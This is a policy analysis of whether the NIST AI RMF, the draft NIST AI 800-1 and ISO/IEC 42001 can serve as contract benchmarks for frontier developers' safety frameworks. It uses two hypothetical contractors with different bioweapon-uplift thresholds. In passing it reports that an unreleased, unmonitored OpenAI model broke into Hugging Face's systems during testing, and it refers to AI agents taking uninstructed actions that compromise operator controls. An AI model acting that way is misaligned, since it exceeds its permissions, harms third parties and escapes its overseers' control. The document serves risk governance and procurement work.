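# Using NIST AI RMF, NIST AI 800-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 as Benchmarks for AI Contractors' Safety Frameworks

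## The three documents and what a contract would use them for

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each of these three publishes a safety framework, a written policy on how the company identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

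Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, which could come from misuse or loss of control. Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for example by building a biological weapon or mounting a major cyberattack. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users in ways they cannot stop or correct, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. US agencies already plan for small versions of loss of control. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency, joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in issuing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant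 actions that nobody instructed and that compromise their operator's controls.

A government that buys from frontier developers can make the contract conditional on an adequate safety framework. The drafter then has to define "adequate", either by spelling out the requirements in the contract or by citing an existing document, which makes that document binding (lawyers call this incorporation by reference). Three documents come up most often as candidates: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (the AI RMF); NIST's draft AI 800-1, on the misuse of foundation models, the large general models on which other products run; and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI.

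### Why cite a standard at all

The appeal of using published documents is mostly practical. Few contracting offices employ anyone who could work out from scratch how a developer should test whether its model helps a novice grow a pathogen. A published document also gives every bidder the same text, which outsiders have had a chance to criticise, so a losing bidder will find it harder to argue that the agency wrote the requirement to favour a competitor.

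In the United States, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 also directs federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies, where practical, instead of ones the government writes for itself. ISO/IEC 42001 comes from such a body, but NIST wrote the AI RMF and AI 800-1 itself. Consulting on them, however widely, doesn't make them consensus standards, so the Act gives a drafter no particular reason to prefer them.

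Voluntary guidance can reach contracts without anyone passing a rule. In *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, the law firm Hogan Lovells told clients in 2024 that NIST guidance can create industry-wide expectations that end up in contract terms. NIST's work within government supports this. In a keynote for the American National Standards Institute's Innovation Summit, Schlenoff described NIST as working closely with agencies' chief AI officers and planning more guidance on using the AI RMF to carry out White House budget office instructions. NIST also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluating AI at the point of procurement.

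Newer texts from the White House are of little use to a drafter. Officials finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, which makes it a poor reference for a contract. Later that month technology executives signed a voluntary framework for self-regulation, as Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, but self-regulation is roughly what a contract condition ought to improve on.

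But a contract that cites a standard also takes on its gaps and optional language. Suppose a clause reads, in full, "The contractor shall follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework." The clause uses "shall", but NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary, and NIST expects organisations to apply it "in varying degrees and capacities". A developer with a detailed safety framework and one with a two-page memo could both plausibly claim to follow it.

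### Who wrote them, and where they stand in December 2026

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to produce the AI RMF. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory led the work, which included a formal request for information, three workshops and two public drafts. NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. It is intended for all organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems, from a bank's fraud-detection team to a frontier developer. The framework has no legal force of its own. NIST has since begun to add profiles, which adapt it to a particular sector, technology or risk. NIST released a profile on generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

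AI 800-1 has a narrower audience and a more troubled history. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, wrote it as one of several guidance documents that NIST had to produce under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* discusses these documents. The first draft appeared on 26 July 2024, with comments open until 9 September, as Akin Gump noted in *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent feedback, and the institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* names model developers as the main audience and describes the practices as voluntary. As its title indicates, the draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025),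 covers misuse and does not address loss of control.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies in Geneva, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Their joint subcommittee on AI drafted the text, and their national members voted on it. The standard is for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI systems, and it is not binding unless a contract or law cites it. The NIST documents are free to download, but anyone who wants to know what a clause citing ISO/IEC 42001 requires has to buy a copy of the standard.

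Of the three documents, only ISO/IEC 42001 is final and has no ordered revision pending. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. More than sixteen months later, NIST does not seem to have published the revision, which it described as still in progress in August 2026. Version 1.0 therefore remains the text to cite. The instruction does not cover biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so the delay probably matters little to a drafter concerned with catastrophic risk. NIST could still change more than the White House asked for, which is a good reason to put the version number and date in the clause.

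AI 800-1 never got past its second draft. Five days after that draft came out, President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Comments closed on 15 March 2025. In December 2025 the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the document as "processing consultation", and no final version has surfaced in the year since. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and its later documents in the AI 800 series cover other subjects. AI 800-2 is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, AI 800-3 covers the statistics of model evaluations, and AI 800-4 covers monitoring models after release.

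In November 2026 the centre returned to a topic close to misuse with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The document's number, SP 2400-801, is easy to confuse with AI 800-1, but the two are separate texts. SP 2400-801 is itself only an initial draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

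A contract can cite a draft if the clause identifies it exactly ("second public draft, January 2025"). The contractor's lawyers are then likely to ask why the government wants to enforce guidance it never finished.

The "SI" in that November title comes from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". CAISI has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, points out that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI and that agencies need not rewrite existing contracts. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reproduces that definition with "Super" in place of "Artificial". A new clause about "SI systems" and a 2023 framework about "AI systems" therefore cover the same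 things, at least for now, though the order also called for proposed legislation on the definition within 60 days. NIST still uses the name "AI RMF" on its *Super intelligence* topic page, which it updated the day after the order, and a clause should use that name too.

### Guidance, management systems and products

The AI RMF and AI 800-1 are voluntary guidance and set no criteria for a company to pass or fail.

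ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which means it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for how safe its product must be. The requirements are written as "shall" sentences, and an organisation either meets them or does not. For example, an organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and keep records of those assessments. It sets its own risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk it is prepared to accept.

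A product safety standard sets requirements for the product itself. For example, the international standard for household appliances limits how hot the handle of a kettle may get. A laboratory measures the handle's temperature, and the kettle passes or fails on that result, regardless of how well the manufacturer manages safety.

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO 9001, the best-known management system standard. ISO 9001 requires a life jacket factory to work consistently and to meet customer and legal requirements, but the requirement that a life jacket float has to come from outside the standard. For a frontier model, there is not yet a product safety standard that could supply the equivalent requirement.

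Part of the reason is the difficulty of measurement. A limit on how much a model may help a would-be poisoner requires an agreed way to measure that help, and NIST was still asking for comments on how to do so in late 2026. The problem extends beyond catastrophic risk. AI standards in general often lack clear metrics, according to a NIST report covered in GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*. A contract drafter who wants a number, or a threshold (a stated level of capability or risk at which a specified action becomes mandatory), may not get one by citing a standard.

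### Following a standard, declaring conformity, holding a certificate

Once a clause cites a document, the government needs a way to check whether the contractor complies. Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows this, such as testing, audit or certification. Companies' claims about standards vary widely in how much conformity assessment supports them.

A company that merely follows a standard uses it internally and perhaps mentions it in its marketing, for example by saying it is "aligned with the NIST AI RMF." That claim commits the company to very little, because nobody has defined what alignment requires.

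A declaration of conformity is more definite. The company formally states, over a signature, that it meets identified requirements, though no outsider need have checked. If that statement is in a contract and turns out to be false, there are consequences. This works only if the requirements are specific enough that a claim to meet them could be false, which would be a problem for a declaration of conformity to the AI RMF.

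Certification is done by an outside firm, called a certification body, which audits organisations against a standard and issues certificates to those that meet it. ISO writes standards but does not certify organisations. Because any firm can issue a certificate, certification bodies can themselves be accredited, which means they are formally recognised as competent and impartial. An unaccredited body may have done a good audit, but the customer has much less reason to believe so.

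Of the three documents, only ISO/IEC 42001 lends itself to certification. NIST runs no certification scheme for the AI RMF or AI 800-1. Some frontier developers could already meet a contract requirement for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate; Anthropic, for example, announced its certificate in January 2025. The certificate shows that an independent firm has audited the developer's management system. It does not certify that any model is safe or that the thresholds in the developer's safety framework are in the right place. It still appeals to drafters because it is short and a contracting officer can check it in minutes, whereas judging a safety framework takes specialists and time.

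A drafter has to settle whether the AI RMF, AI 800-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 are specific enough about catastrophic risk that a frontier developer could fall short of them. The drafter also has to settle whether the government can accept a developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in place of reviewing the developer's own safety framework.

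## Questions a standard must answer to serve as a benchmark

Suppose two frontier developers, Contractor A and Contractor B, bid for the same federal contract. (Both companies and all their numbers are invented.) Each has run the same trial to estimate how much its model would help a novice make a biological weapon, using a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. Novices complete the task 36% of the time with the model and 20% of the time without it, so the model multiplies their success rate by 1.8.

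A's safety framework requires strong safeguards once that ratio passes 1.5, so A must put them in place before release. B's framework requires them only above 3, so B can release its model without them. Both companies document everything, including the reasons for their chosen limits.

An assessor who checks that each contractor has a threshold, follows it and keeps records will pass both. But whether B's model is safe enough to buy depends on whether a limit of 3 is acceptable, and a useful benchmark has to settle that one way or the other. (It could turn out that B is right and A is overcautious.) Eight questions help to show whether a document can do this:

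1. Which hazards must the framework cover?
2. At what points in a model's life must the developer assess it, including while only the company's own staff use it?
3. How must the developer measure capability?
4. What threshold triggers action?
5. What safeguards must then follow?
6. How well must the developer secure the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy?
7. Who can stop development or release?
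8. What evidence would lead two independent assessors to the same verdict?

A document answers one of these questions only if a developer could fail to meet the answer. "The threshold shall be no higher than 2" is an answer, and so is "the agency shall approve the threshold in writing", which contains no number but makes clear who must accept it. "The developer shall set a threshold" is not, because B has already set one. The questions are not equally important. A document could answer the other seven in detail, and B could still pass if the document let B choose the threshold.

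### Where the questions come from

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a way to grade companies' safety frameworks in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, published in September 2024, when only four companies had such a framework in print. Their rubric has seven criteria, such as credibility and external scrutiny, with 21 indicators and grades from A to F. They hoped that public grades would push companies to compete on safety, but conceded that many criteria are hard to measure objectively and that scores might be inconsistent.

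That is tolerable in a league table but much less so in procurement. On this rubric, a C means that a company's effort is "just short of commensurate with the stakes", and a D means that it is not commensurate. A contracting officer would struggle to defend rejecting a bid over that difference.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework. The most useful comparison for a drafter is *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo by 23 authors led from Oxford. It compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with established risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000, which is for any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. It also draws on ISO/IEC Guide 51, on writing safety into standards, and ISO 14971, on medical devices. It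 does not focus on ISO/IEC 42001, because risk management is only one component of a management system.

The memo works through the stages of risk management, from assigning responsibility to choosing mitigations, and finds that safety frameworks and standards have roughly opposite faults. The frameworks are concrete about frontier AI, naming particular dangers and tying capability thresholds to mitigations. But they often don't state what the company means by risk, why a threshold sits where it does, or what a test score implies about the likelihood or severity of harm. The standards require that reasoning, but only in abstract terms, and their drafters did not have frontier models in mind. The standards also go out of date, since ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

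Ziosi and colleagues read published documents, so they could not see what the companies do internally. They chose the five frameworks for being well established, without judging their quality. Some of the detail is now out of date, but the criticisms that matter here still largely hold for the current Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks discussed below.

The other main source, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), proposes a full procedure for AI developers based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nobody has shown that it works at a frontier developer. Campos also co-wrote the memo, so agreement between the two is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

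### Hazards and stages

Ziosi and colleagues point out that risk management standards describe how to look for risks, whereas safety frameworks mostly start from a fixed list. A contract covering catastrophic risk needs the list, because ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's own. A company could apply that definition faithfully and conclude that its biggest risk is losing market share. Campos and colleagues want both approaches. Developers would start from the known risks, drop one only where scientists agree it is negligible or unlikely to apply, and then have testers look for unlisted risks.

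Developers' own lists of risks don't match. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for two grades of chemical and biological weapons work, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company is still working out threat models and tests for several loss-of-control problems, such as models undermining their own safeguards, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If a contract let each developer use its own list, only one of the two companies would have a threshold for a major cyberattack.

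The timing of assessments matters because a model can cause harm before it is sold. An aircraft is mostly dangerous once it flies, but Campos and colleagues note that an AI system could escape control during training. That worry was fairly theoretical in early 2025. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A contract clause that covered only the product delivered to the government would not have applied to this incident.

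OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with capability. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). No replacement seems to have appeared, so the 2025 text is still the one to read.

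Anthropic's policy addresses internal use in Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. The reports cover all publicly deployed models and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. The policy therefore answers the question about timing, but Anthropic decides for itself which other internal models qualify.

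### Measurement

The ratio of 1.8 for Contractors A and B depends heavily on the comparison group. If the novices without the model could use last year's model instead, perhaps 30% of them would succeed, and the ratio would drop to 1.2. Neither contractor would then need strong safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues therefore ask anyone who measures added risk to define the baseline. Anthropic does this for its threshold on novel weapons, giving the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This keeps the baseline from rising as every company's models improve.

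The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low (Anthropic, 2026). A contractor with less scrupulous testers could get a comfortable score just by testing badly. Campos and colleagues want testers to try as hard as a real attacker would, and outsiders to vet the test methods and run their own tests.

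Chance also affects the result. Suppose each group in the trial had 50 people, so that 18 succeeded with the model and 10 without. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 3.5, which includes both contractors' limits and 1, the ratio at which the model gives no help. With 500 people in each group, the interval shrinks to about 1.46 to 2.22, which is below B's limit but still narrowly includes A's.

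So a benchmark needs a rule for uncertain results. Campos and colleagues say evaluations should aim for upper-bound estimates of capability. If an assessor took that to mean the top of the interval, B's trial with 50 people in each group would come out at 3.5, and B would have crossed its own limit. The same data and threshold can give opposite verdicts, depending on a rule that possibly neither contractor has written down.

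### Thresholds

Developers rarely explain why they set a threshold where they did. In the frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues read, Anthropic came closest, by modelling its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Developers also tend to define thresholds in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's current policy has one for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Contractors A and B could disagree about whether a result of 1.8 is significant help, and the wording would support either view. OpenAI's "High" level covers capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and its "Critical" level covers those that could open unprecedented new ones. These definitions are no easier to apply to a number.

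The US aviation regulator gives a firmer answer by limiting catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues want a similar stated risk tolerance for AI, ideally set by regulators. When they wrote, no AI developer had explicitly set one of this kind.

They derive two thresholds from the tolerance, one for a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and one for a measurable sign of how well the mitigations work. Fixing any two of the tolerance and the two thresholds determines the third. In their fictional example, a model that reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, requires "cyber security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

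We can also work backwards from a danger threshold to a risk tolerance. B has chosen to use only ordinary safeguards below its threshold, so it has in effect chosen a risk tolerance, even if it never wrote one down. If we assume, very crudely, that the chance of a real attack rises in proportion to success in the trial, A accepts up to 1.5 times the background risk before it adds strong safeguards, and B accepts up to 3 times.

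Whether triple is too much depends on the background risk. It may not be if that risk is one in ten million a year, but it surely is if the risk is one in a thousand. The trial can't supply that figure, and even complete records from B would contain it only if somebody had estimated it. Campos and colleagues admit that linking capabilities to risk remains difficult, and it is doubtful whether the science can yet support a fixed number. But a document that requires neither a tolerance nor a limit gives an assessor no grounds for objecting to B.

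### Safeguards and model weights

So far, A's framework promises only "strong safeguards". If these turn out to be a filter that blocks the word "anthrax", A is no better than B, even though it looks safer. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks commonly list the mitigations a company may use but rarely explain how it will implement them. Meta's framework was clearer than most about consequences, with thresholds tied to stopping development, withholding release or releasing. Campos and colleagues propose measuring the safeguards themselves, for example by how often users bypass them in a month, and pausing development if the developer can't reach the required level.

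Anthropic's policy has a table that sets out what must follow when a model reaches a threshold, with one column for the company's own plans and another for its recommendations to the whole industry. For the more basic weapons threshold, the company plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, such as classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The industry-wide recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for this threshold, but it does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. A contract that required Anthropic to "comply with its safety framework" would therefore hold it only to its own plans, which are weaker than the recommendations.

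Leaving this question for later also has a drawback. When OpenAI published its current framework in April 2025, it had not yet specified responses to Critical capability, according to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Sixteen months later, the company had a model, Astra, that might be at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirms that Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that the company delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. The delay is to OpenAI's credit, but a government customer would still want to know beforehand what "safeguarded" would mean.

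Security of the weights is a separate question because most safeguards against misuse fail once the model is stolen. A thief can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to drop its refusals. The Oxford memo has little on this, so the case rests mainly on Campos and colleagues, who recommend graded security levels, defined by who could steal the model and checked by outside auditors. Anthropic uses such a scale, from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations call for security roughly in line with RAND's level 4, out of 5, for the most dangerous capabilities, and only for precautions against opportunistic theft at the basic weapons threshold. An assessor can check security against a level on a published scale, but almost any measures would satisfy a requirement for "appropriate security".

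### Who decides, and on what evidence

Established standards make top management accountable for risk and have a separate body oversee it. Campos and colleagues add that the executive who runs the risk process should not make the risky decisions, since whoever makes them is under pressure from launch dates and sales targets. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body. The board and the Trust must both approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the risk. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group is responsible for managing risk, and a board committee provides oversight.

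A contract has to rule out the arrangement in which the vice-president who promised to deliver B's model by March also decides whether 1.8 is a problem, but it doesn't have to prefer any one of the others.

The question about evidence is the hardest, as developers themselves say. Anthropic's policy leaves companies room in how they assess risk, and Anthropic concedes there that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". In February 2026 the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI had similar trouble classifying Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capability.

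Some of this disagreement comes only from bad wording, which a drafter can fix. One of Anthropic's thresholds originally referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling how much researchers get done, which are quite different. The company settled on the rate of improvement, and its current policy gives an example in which a baseline of 9-fold growth a year would have to rise to about 81-fold. Two assessors would now be measuring the same quantity, though they could still disagree about the data.

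Other disagreements remain even when the writing is clear. Two competent assessors could read B's complete file and disagree about the limit of 3. One might accept it because a real weapon is much harder to make than the stand-in task. The other might reject it because tripling a novice's chances is a lot when the harm could be mass casualties. More documentation from B wouldn't resolve this, and neither would a check on whether B followed its own procedures, which B would pass. Anthropic commissions a third-party review of this kind about once a year, covering procedural compliance but not outcomes.

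A numerical rule would end the argument, but it might fix the wrong number for the life of the contract. Anthropic says it avoids precise tests because nobody can yet specify them in advance, and the past year's surprises make that reason hard to dismiss. A contract can allow for this by naming the person or body who decides whether a developer's argument is good enough. Anthropic's policy suggests that third parties should probably play this role for the whole industry. The two assessors might still disagree about B, but B would no longer choose between them.

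## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework settles and leaves open

Contractor B could follow the AI RMF closely and keep its limit of 3 because of how NIST structured the document. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts. Part 1 explains what NIST means by risk and by trustworthy AI. Part 2 contains the Core, a list of outcomes an organisation should achieve, grouped under four headings that NIST calls functions.

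### Four functions and 72 subcategories

Govern applies to the whole organisation and covers its policies, staff training, suppliers and who is responsible for what. Under Map, the organisation studies a particular AI system, including what it is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests for the risks it found while mapping and tracks them over time. Under Manage, it decides what to do about those risks and continues monitoring after release.

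The four functions contain 19 categories, which divide into 72 subcategories. Govern has 6 categories and 19 subcategories, Map has 5 and 18, Measure has 4 and 22, and Manage has 4 and 13. Most subcategories describe an outcome in a sentence or two, such as having a mechanism to inventory AI systems, and few specify a method for achieving it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) calls the framework outcome-based rather than prescriptive.

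An organisation that adopts the framework need not do all of it. NIST says that the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist", and it lets organisations pick among the categories and subcategories. A clause requiring a contractor to "follow" the AI RMF therefore lets the contractor choose which of the 72 subcategories to follow. A drafter who wants the contractor to follow particular subcategories has to name them.

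### One risk, followed through

Four subcategories matter most for B's model and the risk that it helps someone make a biological weapon.

Under GOVERN 1.3, an organisation has a process for deciding how much risk management a system needs, based on the organisation's own risk tolerance. B has a process like this, in which models below B's limit get ordinary testing and safeguards and models above it get more.

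MAP 1.5 reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." B satisfies this by recording that it accepts up to three times the success rate of an unaided novice.

MEASURE 2.6 comes closest to a product requirement. The developer shows that the system it is about to deploy is safe, that it can fail safely, and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. B's trial gave 1.8, which is below its tolerance of 3, so B passes.

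An assessor may not be able to use the word "safe" as an independent standard. NIST takes its definition from an ISO/IEC technical specification, under which a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions", but NIST does not say who defines the conditions. If B defines them as any use that its terms of service allow, a poisoner's use falls outside them.

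MANAGE 1.1 calls for a decision on whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". B's vice-president decides to proceed. B has now satisfied all four subcategories and released its model with ordinary safeguards.

Contractor A has the same result of 1.8 but a tolerance of 1.5, so it fails MEASURE 2.6 until strong safeguards bring the residual risk down. Of the two companies, only the more cautious one risks failing. A clause built on these subcategories would therefore give every bidder a reason to state a high tolerance, possibly after seeing its test results. NIST expects most users to map before they measure but allows them to perform the functions in any order.

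### Why NIST left risk tolerance to the organisation

NIST states in Section 1.2.2 that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and gives several reasons. How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on what the system is for. It also depends on the law and on norms that owners, industries, communities and policymakers set, and these change over time. Organisations have different priorities and resources. People in business, government and universities still disagree about how to weigh harms against costs and benefits.

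These are good reasons for a document addressed to everyone who uses AI. No single figure would suit both a film recommender and a model that can explain virology. But the point about priorities and resources is much weaker for catastrophic risk. A retailer that tolerates a lot of bad recommendations bears most of the financial loss itself. If B tolerates a tripling of novices' success with biological weapons, most of the people at risk are strangers to B, and B's budget is no reason for them to accept more risk.

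NIST says organisations should follow existing rules and guidelines on risk tolerance where a regulator, sector or profession has set them. Where no guidelines exist, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance". No US regulator seems to have set a tolerance for catastrophic risk from frontier models, so B's case depends on what counts as "reasonable". An assessor could argue that 3 is unreasonable, but the AI RMF contains no criteria to support the argument.

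In the same section, NIST concedes that where the difficulties of specifying a risk tolerance remain unresolved, there may be contexts in which a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable" for reducing the risks. B could cite this concession, because catastrophic risk from frontier models is perhaps the best example of such a context.

### When development should stop

Section 1.2.3 is much firmer. NIST writes there that where an AI system presents unacceptable risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. It gives three examples of unacceptable risk: serious damage is imminent, people are already suffering severe harm, or "catastrophic risks are present".

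This would suit a government customer if the meaning of "present" were clear. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. Taken literally, that means a catastrophic risk is present whenever its probability is above zero, so every frontier developer, including A, should already have stopped. NIST is very unlikely to have meant this, because it opens the same section by warning that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive.

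So "present" presumably means present to an unacceptable degree, which depends on the risk tolerance the organisation sets for itself. With a tolerance of 3 and a result of 1.8, B can state in good faith that no catastrophic risk is present.

NIST also does not specify who decides whether a developer must stop. GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk, so the most likely reading is that the developer's own executives decide whether it must stop and when it has managed the risk well enough to resume. Someone could describe OpenAI's partial delay of Astra as ceasing until the risk was under control, or as carrying on with most of the work, and under the AI RMF OpenAI would choose which description applied.

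The passage is also part of the explanatory material in Part 1, and none of the Core's 72 subcategories repeats it, so a contractor could work through the whole Core without reading the instruction to stop. The closest subcategory is MANAGE 2.4, which covers the ability to switch off systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use.

A drafter who wants that instruction in a contract should quote the sentence instead of citing its number, because the web version, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), numbers the passage differently, as 1.1.3.

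### The Generative AI Profile

NIST has adapted the framework once for models like those of the frontier developers. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, or by its number, NIST AI 600-1, describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Ten of them have little to do with catastrophe:

- confabulation, which is false content that a model presents with confidence
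- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias
- poor interactions between people and AI, such as over-reliance
- misinformation and disinformation
- intellectual property
- obscene or abusive content
- opaque supply chains

The other two are "CBRN Information or Capabilities" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and information security, a category that includes making cyberattacks easier.

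The profile does not list loss of control. NIST limited it to risks with existing evidence and left out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. That choice was defensible in July 2024, but it is much less so now that an unreleased OpenAI model has broken into Hugging Face during testing. NIST wrote that later versions might add risks, but a contract that cites the July 2024 text incorporates only the risks listed in that version.

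NIST is fairly relaxed about risk in the CBRN entry. The studies it relied on found that language models gave someone planning a biological attack minimal help beyond what a search engine offers. Making and using a weapon would still take expertise, materials and equipment. NIST also discussed biological design tools, which are specialised models trained on scientific data and may offer design abilities that chatbots lack. It suggested monitoring how well AI tools can assist weapons planning and what data and equipment they can access. The draft called this category just "CBRN Information", as quoted in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024). The final title is an improvement, because a model that helps to design a pathogen may be more dangerous than one that looks up information about a known pathogen.

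The evidence in the entry is now old, and NIST applied it only to the models of the time. B could still quote "minimal assistance" to an assessor in 2026, even though B's own trial found that novices with the model succeeded nearly twice as often as those without it.

### How checkable the suggested actions are

Most of the profile consists of suggested actions, more than 200 of them by Dhiman's account. About 30 are tagged CBRN. Each action has its own identifier, so a contract can cite one without the rest. The actions vary a good deal in whether an assessor could check them.

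GV-1.3-003 is probably the most useful for catastrophic risk. Before developing highly capable models, a developer establishes a test plan and a response policy for CBRN "and/or" offensive cyber capabilities. An assessor can compare the date on the plan with the date training began, and a developer who wrote the plan afterwards has failed. But NIST does not define "highly capable", and "and/or" would let a developer test for cyberattacks and skip weapons. The response policy could also prescribe almost any response. (NIST's wording has the model doing the misusing, where it presumably meant a person. A drafter should correct that too.)

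MS-1.3-003 is easier to check. It concerns structured feedback exercises such as red-teaming, in which people probe a model for harmful behaviour and other flaws. The people who conduct these exercises should not be directly involved in developing the same model, so an assessor only needs to compare a list of testers with a list of developers. This separation guards against one kind of bias but doesn't ensure that the tests are good.

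Under GV-1.3-007, a developer devises a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk". This is the profile's closest equivalent to the stopping passage, but it is weaker because the developer only needs to have a plan. B could satisfy it with two pages on what it would do if a model scored above 3. A neighbouring action, GV-1.3-006, has a broader trigger than the stopping passage, because it covers large-scale risks that "could occur", whereas the AI RMF passage covers catastrophic risks that "are present". However, its consequence is milder, since the organisation only re-evaluates its risk tolerance. B could do that quickly and conclude that 3 is still acceptable.

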